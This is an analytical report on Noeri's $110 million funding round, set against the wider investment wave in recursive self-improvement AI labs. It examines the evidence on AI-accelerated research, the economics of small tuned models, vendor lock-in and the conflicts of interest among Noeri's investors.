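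The table lists only closed rounds. Huxiu reports talks at much higher valuations, saying that Mirendil was discussing $5 billion within a quarter and that Discovery Loop sought $50 billion soon after raising its first billion. Dean's December announcement covers only the seed round.

Noeri's $110 million is 17% of what Recursive raised, 10% of Ineffable's round and 9% of Discovery Loop's. Without Sakana AI's 2025 round, the rounds in the table add up to about $3.6 billion. Ineffable and Discovery Loop account for nearly two thirds of that, and Noeri for 3%.

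Much of the funding gap comes from how much computing each company has to buy. Discovery Loop has $28 million for each of its 43 people and Recursive about $26 million for each of its 25, because both expect to spend heavily on computing. Noeri has under $6 million for each of the 19 people on its founding team. It can work with models that other companies have trained, and the small models its researchers have studied cost little to tune. Its smaller round doesn't mean investors thought less of it.

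The amounts raised also aren't enough to work out what Noeri is worth. New investors got about 7% of Ricursive and 22% of Ineffable. If Noeri sold a stake in that range, its valuation would be between about $500 million and $1.6 billion.

### How much money went in altogether

The most quoted total is from 14 October, when Xiaofanzhuo, a Chinese outlet that covers startups, estimated that investors had put more than $3 billion into recursive self-improvement in six months and more than $5 billion since January. In the article, which Huxiu republished, the outlet calls this an "incomplete count" and doesn't list the deals included.

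The six-month figure can be reconstructed from five companies' deals. Ineffable, Recursive, Mirendil and Discovery Loop (at the $1 billion then reported) come to $2.95 billion, and Chaoyan's two rounds take the total just past $3 billion. Four deals make up almost all of the estimate, so it depends heavily on which companies are counted. Ineffable alone accounts for more than a third of the total, although it has not said that its AI will do AI research.

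The figure since January is harder to check. For it to be right, companies must have raised about $2 billion in the first three and a half months of the year, but the article describes no American or European round from that period. Ricursive's $300 million would account for a small part. AMI Labs, which Yann LeCun co-founded, raised $1.03 billion in March, but it aims to build AI that understands the physical world, so a total that includes it would measure investment in new AI research companies rather than in self-improving AI specifically.

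Neither figure includes Noeri, which announced its round a month later.

### What would make this a wave

A series of deals can be a wave in several senses. The companies may be building the same kind of technology, one development may explain why they could all raise money, or they may share only a label. The difference matters to an investor in Noeri because each connection carries a different risk. If Recursive's experiments fail, that is bad news for companies building the same kind of technology. If investors lose interest in AI, every company that depended on their enthusiasm suffers, whatever it was building. A shared label carries much less risk, though a ban on "self-improving AI" could still hurt the companies it describes.

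Recursive, Discovery Loop, Mirendil and Sakana AI share the idea of automated AI research, and Yuanhuan seems close to it. Ineffable, Ricursive and Noeri don't share it. Noeri could succeed even if AI never designs a good experiment on AI, as long as the company keeps making its customers' agents cheaper and more accurate.

A shared cause is more plausible for the whole group, but there are at least two candidates. One is a belief that self-improvement is the next source of progress, and the other is investors' willingness to pay a great deal for famous researchers. Claw Times notes that TechCrunch calls such billion-dollar first rounds "coconut rounds", and puts Ineffable in the same class as AMI Labs.

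The sums fit the second explanation well. Dean and Silver, the best-known founders, raised the most. Mirendil's less famous pair raised a sixth of what Dean's company did for a similar idea, and Chaoyan's founder raised even less, though Chinese rounds tend to be smaller. AMI Labs raised its billion without promising self-improvement. Backing famous founders may be reasonable, since they have built important systems before, but the pattern makes it hard to treat the investments as support for one technical theory.

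Governments may also have national motives for investing. The Zhongguancun Science City Fund, a state-backed investor in Chaoyan, calls recursive self-improvement the key path to the next generation of AI. Huxiu interprets the fund's investment partly as an attempt to secure China's position, and the British fund's stake in Ineffable may have a similar purpose.

### The investors' argument

Investors do have a technical argument as well. Huxiu's account of it comes down to this:

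1. Larger training runs bring smaller gains than they used to, so the industry needs another source of progress.
2. AI already speeds up AI research, and the gains could compound.
3. Shares in the right companies are cheap now compared with what they will cost once the approach works.
4. A small team can compete with the large labs.

Huxiu doesn't state the claim about small teams explicitly, but the investments make little sense without it, because an investor who accepted the other claims but doubted this one could buy shares in Google's parent company instead.

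### Are larger training runs paying off less?

In one sense, the returns from more training computation have always diminished. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models released up to March 2025 and found that ten times as much training computation multiplies a model's odds of a right answer on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, by about 2.2. A model that scores 50% would reach 69% with ten times the computation, 83% with a hundred times and 91% with a thousand times. Each step takes ten times as much computation as the one before and adds fewer points, partly because no score can exceed 100%.

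The best evidence for the investors is GPT-4.5, a very large model that OpenAI released in early 2025. Developers measure pretraining, the first stage of training, by a model's loss, which is lower when the model predicts text better. 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than OpenAI's o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but a lower score (137 against 149) on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. OpenAI had gained more from extra reinforcement learning than from extra pretraining.

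On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's own pretraining record in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). The essay is mainly about how labs could agree to slow down, but it bears directly on the investors' argument. It reports that algorithmic progress, meaning better methods rather than more computation, has been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

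This supports the investors' case less than it first seems to. It suggests that enormous training runs were not the main source of recent progress, since Anthropic presumably would have done larger ones if they had been the best use of its chips. Anthropic also saves money by serving smaller models, so its choice isn't proof. But progress has not stalled while the industry waits for a new idea. Anthropic's loss fell by 0.034 between March 2023 and February 2025, or about 0.018 a year, and by 0.025 between April and November 2026, or about 0.043 a year. The second rate depends on an unreleased November model. Among released models, the loss fell by 0.013 between April's Mythos Preview and Fable 5.2, which is a smaller acceleration.

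OpenAI's pretraining loss curve bends more sharply. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. OpenAI measured the loss on its own code, so some of the change may be specific to programming. The result is still very hard to reconcile with the belief that pretraining can no longer improve models much.

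Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of the performance of frontier models to computation. This seems to contradict Kaplan, but the two accounts mostly cover different periods. Between 2022 and early 2025, the computation behind the top models grew about 5,000-fold, while methods shared across the industry produced a 7.5-fold gain. If training runs have since stopped growing so fast, methods would account for more of the progress. Estimates of progress from methods also differ. The 7.5-fold gain works out at roughly 3.5-fold a year, while Epoch AI estimates that the computation needed for a given capability falls about sixfold each year.

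Kaplan's evidence also covers only "most" Claude models, so the largest ones could have used more than 10²⁶ operations, as Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a discussion on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). Anthropic has a stake in the question because it wants lawmakers to lower the computation threshold at which safety rules apply.

The investors' case would be stronger without the claim that scaling is failing. If better methods now drive progress, whoever finds them fastest has the advantage, and an automated researcher is valuable whether or not larger training runs still improve models. But the same evidence shows that the large labs are finding those methods quickly themselves.

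### How strong is the evidence that AI speeds up AI research?

The main support is METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. A small METR team spent 11 weeks studying internal performance data, training computation and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the acceleration and is confident that faster growth in computation doesn't explain it. On a simple reading, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help.

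The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when models from other labs are included. Outsiders can't check a majority of the evidence that METR's evaluators found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Other people in a position to know also think AI is speeding up AI development. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads Google DeepMind, attributes its recent advances and faster releases partly to recursive self-improvement, according to Faridi (2026), in *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement*. Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, a doubling of the pace of progress plausibly due to AI. Cotra (2026),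 in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already met that threshold.

The blogger nostalgebraist raises a good objection in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it began training models to reason with large-scale reinforcement learning, and Anthropic's doubled in late 2025. Anthropic may simply have gotten the same benefit later, in which case its coding agents deserve little of the credit. Epoch AI also links the industry's 2024 acceleration to reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

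OpenAI's loss curve weakens this objection but doesn't remove it. Labs measure pretraining loss before reinforcement learning begins, so a late start on reinforcement learning can't directly explain why the loss began to fall faster in 2026. Help from AI is an obvious candidate. But 凤凰网 reports that METR found OpenAI's scores on broad capability tests had not accelerated nearly as much as its loss.

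For the gains to compound, the acceleration has to continue. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR saw no strong diminishing returns that would prevent this, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. One possible bottleneck is that many new methods help much more at large scale. A technique might save 10% of the computation in a tiny training run and three quarters of it in a huge one. If so, past progress depended partly on growing computation, and a lab with AI researchers but no new chips would progress more slowly than the record suggests. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts this but expects the effect to be small. He guesses that labs measure their progress every few months, too short a time for growth in computation to contribute much to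 the measured rate.

All this evidence comes from companies with huge computing clusters and models that nobody else can use. Anthropic's best internal model scored 186.3 on its capability index in November, compared with 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2, its strongest released model. A startup that rents Fable 5.2 therefore has a weaker research assistant than Anthropic's staff do, and the terms of use restrict what the startup may build. AI probably speeds up AI research at a startup, but it may speed up research at the startup's rivals more.

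### Is it cheap to get in early?

Investors often picture AI progress as a ladder. Huxiu cites Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese lab DeepSeek, whose version has models learn to reason step by step, then to act as general agents, then to learn continually, and finally to develop their own successors. On this ladder, the industry would now be between general agents and continual learning. Huxiu describes buying shares now as paying for a ticket to the final rung. One investor told the outlet that research may now be the product itself rather than a cost that comes before it.

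Mirendil's talks appear to support this. If new investors do value the company at $5 billion, up from $1 billion in June, the first investors' shares will be worth five times as much on paper. But they can't spend that gain until somebody buys their shares, and a rising price mostly shows that other investors now hold the same belief.

Whether these investments are cheap depends on the companies' chances of success. Suppose that Ineffable has a 5% chance of success and is otherwise worthless, and that later rounds halve the stakes of its first investors. To break even on average, those investors need Ineffable to be worth about $204 billion if it succeeds. If the chance is 20%, $51 billion is enough. Mirendil's investors, who paid a fifth of the price, need a fifth of those values. AI companies have grown enormously, so all of these outcomes are possible, but the investments aren't obviously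 bargains, and breaking even after ten years would be a poor return.

A fund can spread its risk by investing in several startups, as the Shanghai Future Industries Fund has done with three of the Chinese ones. This helps if the startups fail for separate reasons, but much less if the large labs automate AI research first, because the startups could then all fail together.

### Can a small team keep up?

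Ripple is the strongest evidence that it can. Ricursive Intelligence's *Introducing Ripple-65B Preview, a Frontier Open-Weight Model* reports a total research and development cost of $32 million. The model scored 80.5 on TerminalBench 2.1, a test of agents that work through a computer's command line. The previous best American open-weight model, Reflection's Beam, scored 80.1 with almost eight times as many parameters and, by Ricursive's estimate, ten times the cost.

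The cost seems credible. Ripple has 65 billion parameters, all active, and was trained on 12 trillion tokens. The training-cost formula used earlier gives 4.7 × 10²⁴ operations, or about $10 million at $3 per GPU-hour and 400 trillion useful operations a second. That leaves $22 million for experiments and later training. The figure for Beam is less certain, because it relies on a reported commitment of $150 million a month for computing and on the assumption that Beam used nearly all of it for two months.

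At the same prices, 10²⁶ operations cost about $208 million. If frontier models need less than that, Recursive, Ineffable and Discovery Loop could each pay to train one out of their first round, but Noeri could not. Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier in future without exceeding 10²⁶ operations in any one run.

But a lab needs more than one run to find the right methods. It spends heavily on failed experiments, artificial training data and reinforcement learning, and Kaplan still calls computation perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Ricursive's budget is a small-scale example, with the main training run accounting for less than a third of it. Ripple also built on public work by the Allen Institute for AI and others, and its record is only for American open-weight models, not the best closed models.

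Mertens and colleagues help explain how Ripple can be impressive without threatening the leaders. They found that clever methods matter a great deal below the frontier, where some developers of small models use computation up to 61 times as efficiently as others. At the frontier, the developers with the most computation usually won. Their data end in March 2025, before the period Kaplan describes, so the frontier may have become more open since then. So far, no small team has shown that it can overtake Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, though one has shown that it can build an excellent small model.

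Noeri depends little on this argument, because it isn't trying to overtake anyone at the frontier and could do good business whether scaling slows down or speeds up. Its founders' fame and the popularity of self-improving AI probably made the money easier to raise, so its round may share a cause with the others, but its technical case has to be judged separately.

### The autumn fall in AI shares

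The later rounds became public during a sharp fall in AI-related shares. Noeri announced its $110 million in mid-November, and Discovery Loop its $1.2 billion in early December. These dates don't show that private investors stayed confident as shares fell, because a startup and its lead investor usually agree on terms weeks or months before announcing a round. In the meantime, lawyers draw up the documents, other investors join, and the company may wait for a convenient moment to announce. Xiaofanzhuo was already counting about $1 billion for Discovery Loop in mid-October, so at most the last $200 million could reflect a later decision. Noeri has not said when it agreed its terms.

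Private prices also react slowly. A listed company's share price changes throughout the trading day, while a startup gets a new price only when it sells shares. Venture firms can go on investing through a downturn because pension funds and endowments have already promised them the money. Lower share prices hurt startups later, if they reduce what a startup could fetch on the stock market or from a buyer, and therefore what its next investors will offer.

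The talks will therefore be a better guide to investors' mood than the announcements were. By mid-October, Mirendil was discussing a valuation of $5 billion and Discovery Loop one of $50 billion. If either company closes a round near that valuation in 2027, investors will have accepted it knowing that share prices had fallen.

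## The argument for specialised AI that companies own

Noeri's founders want many organisations to have AI of their own, which is a different ambition from automating AI research. Choi and Guestrin explain it in *The Plural of Intelligence*, an essay on Noeri's website. Combined with what they told reporters at the launch, their argument runs as follows:

1. Companies have to choose between the best models, which many can't afford, and cheaper models that give worse results.
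2. On a company's own work, a specialised system can beat a general one.
3. Depending on one central supplier of AI is like depending on one outside consultant who works for all your rivals too, may alter the contract at any time and will never join the staff.
4. Companies should therefore build and own their AI.

The essay also claims that if a few people owned a single superintelligence, its blind spots would "become the world's blind spots". This social claim could be true even if owning AI were a poor deal for most companies, so it needs its own test.

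### Do companies have to choose between price and quality?

For hard work, they do. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines tests of coding, science, office work and general knowledge into an Intelligence Index. The figures below come from two of its pages, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* and *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Index score | Cost per task |
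|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 65 | $26.54 |
| Muse Wonder | Meta | 44 | $6.95 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic | 36 | $0.41 |
| Muse Ember | Meta | 36 | $0.14 |

Fable 5.2 is far ahead of Ember but costs about 190 times as much per task. On some kinds of work, however, paying more doesn't get better results. Ember scored 68.1% on AutomationBench-AA, a test of automating office work, level with Muse Wonder and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Ember's main weakness is factual knowledge. It answered only 21.1% of the questions on a knowledge test correctly, mostly because it declined to answer 64% of them. That might matter less to an insurer whose agent looks everything up in the claim file.

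Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) recommends Ember for "the work agents repeat all day", including routing, extracting information and reading long documents. A company would give a small tuned model much the same jobs, so the tuned model often has to beat Ember rather than Fable, which leaves little money to save. In the earlier example, tuning and review cost the insurer $10,000 a month. Ember costs 14 cents a task, so even a tuned model that cost nothing to run would have to replace it on more than 71,000 tasks a month to cover that.

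Prices also change quickly. Anthropic charges 20% less per token for Fable 5.2 than for its predecessor, according to *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026). A cut that size would eliminate nearly all of the insurer's saving from routing in the earlier example.

But a lower price per token doesn't always mean a lower bill. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Fable 5.1 leads the AI index but costs 20% more* (2026) reports that Fable 5.1 cost 20% more per task than Fable 5, despite a 75% cut in the price of rereading stored text. Cheap models can also become more expensive. Google is about to double the price of Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026).

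Guestrin is right that companies face a trade-off, but the trade-off depends on the task and can change within weeks. This is a stronger argument for a service that keeps testing models on the customer's own work than for any particular small model.

### Can a small tuned model beat a leading one?

Su and colleagues compared their small model with GPT-5, and Choi also used GPT-5 as the comparison when describing the Stanford biology project. Newer models have long since overtaken GPT-5. Few comparisons use a model that is still leading when the results appear, because training a small model and publishing a careful test can take longer than the labs take to release a better one.

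In April 2025, the startup OpenPipe compared OpenAI's o3, released that month, with an open-weight model of 14 billion parameters that it had trained to answer questions by searching a person's email. OpenPipe reported that its model got 96% of the answers right, against 90% for o3, at less than a fiftieth of the cost. The company sold this kind of training and chose the task, but the result is plausible. Searching an inbox is a narrow job with a few tools and clear answers, so a small model can practise almost everything it will need.

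Many of an agent's steps are narrow in this way. Belcak and colleagues at Nvidia estimated in 2025 that small models could handle 40–70% of the calls that three open agent systems made to large ones. *Exstill* (2026), a paper about a chip for running language models, cites their estimate and another, that a 7-billion-parameter model is 10 to 30 times cheaper to run than one with 70 to 175 billion. If every call to a large model cost the same, those figures would imply savings of 36% to 68%, before the costs of tuning, review and extra mistakes.

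*Exstill* also cites an 8-billion-parameter model that was trained to pick the right tool from a library of more than 10,000. It beat a model 50 times its size on ToolBench, a test of tool use. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a bigger model isn't necessarily better, as Ricursive's Ripple showed.

Medicine is a natural use for specialised models, but the savings can be tiny. *DeepLens Diagnosis Agent* (2026) describes a diagnostic system built on a small model and puts its cost at 0.72 cents a case, against 1.28 cents for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The paper calls the difference "material" for a clinic with 10,000 cases a year, though that clinic would save only $56 a year. A hospital would need a better reason to choose the small model, such as keeping patients' records on its own machines, which the paper also mentions. On accuracy, the paper reports that a 7-billion-parameter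 medical model scored 88.2% on standard medical tests, while general Llama models scored 24%. This shows that medical training helps a small model a great deal, but not whether the result is better than a leading general model.

Choosing between leading general models saves little either. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) compared the leading models of July and August 2026 and found that none was best at everything, which fits Noeri's view that no single model will dominate. A router that could choose only between GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 did as well as one that always picked the best model for each kind of task. But a router that picked the cheapest model within one point of the best cut costs by only 5%. To save more, a company has to accept a bigger drop in quality or train a cheap model until the drop disappears. Noeri's ability to train models is therefore more important to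 its offer than its ability to choose between them.

### How long the advantage lasts

A model that a company tunes today will have to compete with next year's general models. In 2023, Bloomberg described BloombergGPT, a 50-billion-parameter model it had trained from scratch, partly on its own archive of financial documents. OpenAI released GPT-4 the same month. Later tests found that GPT-4, with no special financial training, correctly answered about 76% of questions on a test of reasoning over company reports, on which BloombergGPT had scored 43%.

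Microsoft researchers did something similar in medicine that year. They got GPT-4 to 90.2% on a set of medical exam questions without training it further, ahead of the 86.5% that Google had reported for Med-PaLM 2, a model it had tuned for medicine. They gave GPT-4 well-chosen examples, had it reason through each question several times and took the most common answer. Noeri also offers improvements to the scaffold like these, so it could sometimes benefit from progress that makes its customers' tuned models obsolete.

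A tuned model can lose its lead quickly. Suppose the best general model gets 10% of the insurer's difficult claims wrong and a small tuned model gets 6% wrong. If new general models make a third fewer mistakes each year, they catch up with the tuned model in about 15 months. The insurer can stay ahead by tuning a newer open-weight model every year, but it has to pay for the tuning each time.

*Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026) advises political scientists to tune the latest general model on their own task instead of building a new specialised one every few years. ConfliBERT, a specialised model for analysing text about political conflict, has lost some of its advantage because general models now learn from so much text that they pick up most of the specialised vocabulary. If businesses follow the same advice, their most durable asset will be their records of good and bad work, together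 with the tests made from them. They can use these to train and check each new model, while the old model's parameters lose their value.

This erosion should be weaker in some subjects. In DatologyAI's *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), researchers mixed specialised material on chemistry, music and mathematical proofs into a model's first stage of training instead of adding it only at the end. In subjects far from ordinary web text, a model with 1 billion parameters trained this way beat a standard one with 3 billion. It also lost less of its general knowledge during later tuning. The result is encouraging for companies with unusual data, such as a laboratory with decades of unpublished measurements. It is less encouraging for Noeri, whose stated research is on lightweight updates to existing models. These updates cost less than training a new model, but they may gain less from the same data.

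Specialised models are also less useful outside their speciality. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) examined general models that their developers had trained further on code or mathematics. The extra training rarely improved performance on anything else, and the mathematics models lost noticeably more of their earlier knowledge than the others. Larger models lost less. An insurer with separate small models for windscreen claims, water damage and letters would still want a general model for claims that fit none of them.

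### Is a shared model like a shared consultant?

Companies often hire consultants who also advise their competitors, sometimes because those consultants know what the rest of the industry is doing. Davison (2026) says in *The insight economy is over* that clients paid premium rates partly for that knowledge. Companies also run essential operations on cloud services and accounting software that their rivals use. The founders have a stronger case when they warn against relying on a *single* supplier, but a company can avoid that by renting models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, without owning any.

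A shared model also differs from a shared consultant, who remembers what the last client did. OpenAI and Anthropic say that by default they don't train their models on business customers' data, so one insurer's claims shouldn't end up improving another's agent. If that promise holds, the bigger problem is that every insurer gets equally good advice and none gains an advantage. *Consulting firms were never really selling slides* (Neely, 2026) summarises an essay in which Rod Moshtagi and Sayash Kapoor make this point about analysis. They conclude that the advantage moves to putting the analysis into practice. That means persuading managers, changing procedures and taking responsibility, and owning a model does little to help with any of these.

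The founders' complaint about changing terms is the most convincing part of the comparison. On 23 October 2026, OpenAI shut down seventeen models, along with the versions that customers had tuned. Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) gives 6 January as the deadline for retraining. Between mid-December and late January, OpenAI is also due to shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and Anthropic is due to retire Claude Opus 4.5. A company that spent months tuning one of OpenAI's retired models has to redo that work on OpenAI's schedule. It could have kept using an open-weight model on its own machines for as long as it liked.

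It would have been using a weaker model, though. When Artificial Analysis launched a new version of its index in October, the best open-weight model scored 46 and the best closed one 58. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), the gap had widened from 3 points to 12, though new and revised tests in the index may explain part of the increase. Since then Fable 5.2 has reached 65. A company that insists on owning its model gives up a lot of ability on open-ended work, but this doesn't matter for a narrow job that a tuned model already does well.

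### What a customer would own

Noeri's customers keep their data and the workflows and models they build, according to Dina. They therefore wouldn't have to start from nothing if they left, but their agent may depend on models they don't own. If Noeri trains a small model to direct Claude and GPT-6 for the insurer, the insurer owns the small model and rents the models that do the hardest work. Replacing those rented models could make the agent much worse, as happened to Orchestrator when Su and colleagues replaced the models it had trained with.

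Nor does owning the agent necessarily include the software that improves it. A customer that left without that software would have an agent that still worked but no longer learned, much like the ordinary models Noeri criticises. Before signing, the insurer should find out whether it can:

- download the trained parameters in a standard format and run them without Noeri's software;
- take the history of corrections, tests and approved changes with it;
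- stop Noeri from using what it learned at the insurer to help a competitor.

The last of these is the objection the founders raise against the central supplier. Noeri will presumably want several insurers as customers, and working for them will make it better at insurance. If it carries those lessons from one insurer to the next, it will be acting like the consultant in the essay.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which supply closed models, have also for years forbidden customers to use their services to develop competing models. OpenAI's 2023 business terms made an exception for models that classify or organise data, as long as the customer didn't distribute them. A small model that only sorts claims for the insurer would have fitted that exception. It is less clear whether a model that writes letters to claimants counts as a competing model. It doesn't compete with ChatGPT in any ordinary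 sense, but it replaces work the insurer used to pay OpenAI for.

The restriction could affect Noeri more than most companies, because its system learns from an agent's daily work. If the agent runs on a closed model, the records of that work are full of text the closed model wrote. Training a model on its own attempts, as in Orchestrator and self-distillation, largely avoids the problem. Copying the closed model's best letters would be easier but riskier.

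### Would many AIs have fewer blind spots?

Suppose five insurers each wrongly refuse 10% of applicants. If their mistakes are independent, an applicant has only a 0.001% chance of being wrongly refused by all five. If all five use the same model and give it the same information, the chance rises to 10%. Each insurer's error rate is 10% in both cases, so none of them would see the problem in its own figures.

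The founders are right about that danger, but having many models doesn't guarantee independent mistakes. A 2025 study of correlated errors by Elliot Kim and colleagues found that, on one set of tests, when two language models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models tended to share more errors, even when the models came from different companies. *Artificial Hivemind*, a 2025 paper Choi co-wrote, found that different companies' models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended questions.

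Tuning on a company's own data should make models differ more, though probably not enough. Most companies would start from one of a few open-weight models and inherit its blind spots. The Noeri team's Orchestrator and AgentFlow both started from Alibaba's Qwen models.

The wider political argument predates Noeri. *How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021) objected to a vision of AI that concentrates power and decisions in "an engineering elite", and preferred systems that support human creativity and cooperation. Company ownership would spread power more widely than a single superintelligence would, but only among companies. Insurance claimants, for example, gain no say over a model when the insurer owns it instead of renting it.

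Blind spots also give a company little reason to buy specialised AI. If an insurer pays to be different from the other four, the benefit goes mostly to applicants the others refused. The insurer gains only if it can find good customers among them. It might, but Noeri will still have to sell mainly on cost and quality.

### Who else sells this

Thinking Machines Lab, founded by former OpenAI technology chief Mira Murati, makes similar arguments for a future with many models, as Wheatley points out. Its Tinker service, launched in 2025, suits companies with their own machine learning engineers. The engineers write the training procedure, Thinking Machines runs it on its chips, and the engineers can download the trained model. Tinker handles the difficult work of coordinating many GPUs, but the customer still has to decide what to train and how to judge it.

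The large labs and cloud companies let customers tune their models. A customer typically uploads examples or a scoring program and gets a private version of a closed model, which it can use but not take elsewhere. Amazon's Nova Forge, announced in December 2025, goes further by letting customers add their data to partly trained versions of Amazon's models. This resembles the early mixing that worked well for DatologyAI.

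Applied Compute is probably the closest match to Noeri. Three former OpenAI researchers founded it in 2025 to train agents on a company's own data and know-how. It named the coding company Cognition and the delivery company DoorDash among its early customers. OpenPipe, the startup behind the email model, also trained small models on customers' work until the cloud company CoreWeave bought it in September 2025.

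| Seller | Who decides what to change | What it changes | What the customer can take away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tinker | The customer's engineers | Open-weight models | The trained parameters |
| Large labs' tuning services | The customer | The lab's own closed models | Its data, but not the model |
| Applied Compute | Its engineers, with the customer | Agents and the models inside them | Depends on the contract |
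| Noeri | Its software proposes, and a person approves | Instructions, tools, choice of model and the models themselves | Its data, workflows and models |

Noeri offers more than a tuning service. The insurer also pays it to work out whether the problem calls for a better instruction, a cheaper model or more training. Noeri has no general model of its own to promote, so it can recommend whichever works best. Neely notes that consulting firms are neutral in the same way, and that the AI labs are building their own teams to deploy AI inside companies.

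Customers can also do parts of the job cheaply themselves. DSPy, a free program that began at Stanford, rewrites an agent's instructions and keeps the versions that score best on the user's examples. A programmer with a good coding agent could build a simple version of the whole loop. Noeri has to outperform these alternatives by enough to justify its fee. That is probably easiest where mistakes are expensive and the work keeps changing.

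### Which comparison fits the size of the round

These sellers are a better comparison for Noeri than Recursive or Discovery Loop, because they compete with Noeri for the same budgets. A customer deciding whether to buy from Noeri would be unlikely to consider hiring Recursive instead. Noeri's research does overlap with the two labs', particularly on systems that generate their own training data, and the company hopes to work on scientific discovery.

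Noeri's $110 million is small compared with what the research labs have raised, but large for a company that sells tuning. Applied Compute had raised $80 million when it introduced itself in late 2025, and OpenPipe's seed round was under $7 million. Thinking Machines, which also sells tuning, raised $2 billion in 2025, but much of that money is for training its own models. If Noeri grew to 100 people costing $400,000 each a year, its round would pay them for almost three years, with nothing left over for computing.

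Noeri also faces a stricter test when compared with sellers, because a company that sells savings to businesses needs customers fairly soon, while a research lab can go years without revenue if its investors still believe in the research. If Noeri is worth $500 million, near the bottom of the range estimated earlier, and investors eventually value it at ten times its yearly revenue, it needs $50 million a year to justify that price. That would take about 700 customers paying the $6,000 a month that tuning cost in the insurer example.

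## Noeri's eight investors and what each stands to gain

Noeri's three strategic investors, Nvidia, Snowflake and Cisco, may earn money from what Noeri's customers buy, even if its shares never rise. The five venture firms can gain only from the shares. Several of the eight also own stakes in companies that compete with Noeri or supply the models it uses, so its success could reduce the value of their other investments.

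### Menlo Ventures and its stake in Anthropic

Menlo partner Venky Ganesan said the firm led the round because, in Kim's paraphrase, Noeri is an extremely rare case of world-class academic research going straight into business use. That is a reason to back the founders, but it doesn't show how many companies will pay for the product.

In June 2026, Menlo announced two new funds totaling $3 billion, its largest raise in 50 years, according to The Next Web (2026). One of them, Menlo Ventures XVII, invests in companies from the seed stage to Series A, which is usually the first large round after seed. Venture firms typically charge the institutions that invest in a fund about 2% a year and keep 20% of the profits. If Menlo put a hypothetical $50 million into Noeri and the stake grew tenfold, the partners would keep $90 million of the $450 million profit.

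Even that would be small beside Menlo's investment in Anthropic. Menlo Ventures first bought shares in May 2023, before Anthropic had launched a product or earned any revenue, then led its next round and joined the one after that. It has invested about $1 billion in total, and by June 2026 the stake was worth about $14 billion. Renbarger (2026) reports that the $1 billion is ten times as much as Menlo has invested in any other company, and that its 2015 and 2018 funds had produced middling returns. A 1% fall in Anthropic's value would reduce the value of Menlo's stake by about $140 million, more than Noeri's entire round.

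Menlo therefore owns part of a company that sells expensive models and part of another that helps customers use them less. In the earlier routing example, the insurer cut its monthly spending on the expensive model from $30,000 to $9,000. If that model were Claude and 700 companies did the same, Anthropic would lose about $176 million a year in sales. If investors value Anthropic at ten times its revenue, its value would fall by roughly $1.8 billion, and Menlo's stake of about 1.6% would fall by $27 million. But 700 customers would also justify a $500 million valuation for Noeri. If Menlo owns a tenth of Noeri, that stake would be worth $50 million.

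So Menlo could want Noeri to succeed even if all of its customers' savings came out of Anthropic's revenue. Anthropic's loss would probably be smaller than that, because some customers would use other labs' models and others would spend their savings on giving agents more work. The conflict would be more serious if, for example, Noeri had to choose between replacing Claude and making Claude work better. A Menlo partner advising Noeri on that choice would have a financial reason to favor improving Claude, because Menlo has $14 billion at stake in Anthropic.

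Menlo also has reasons to want the companies to work together. It runs the $100 million Anthology Fund with Anthropic, which backs startups that build on Anthropic's models. In market research published in December 2025, Menlo estimated that open-weight models made up 11% of companies' language model use, down from 19% a year earlier. If that is right, most of Noeri's customers will already have agents that run on closed models, and many will keep using those models for the hardest steps.

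Menlo Ventures also offers practical help from partners who used to run technology and product teams, including Tim Tully, the former chief technology officer of Splunk, and Joff Redfern, the former product chief of Atlassian. Both have worked at companies that sell software to large businesses, experience that a founding team of mostly academics is most likely to lack.

### Madrona and NEA, which had backed Guestrin before

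Madrona and NEA already knew Guestrin as a founder because both had invested in his company Turi, which sold tools for building applications that use machine learning. The company was first called GraphLab and then Dato, according to Stanford University's *Carlos Ernesto Guestrin*. Seedtable's *Turi* lists two funding rounds, $6.8 million in 2013 and $18.5 million in 2015. Madrona and NEA funded the first and joined the second, which Vulcan Capital led.

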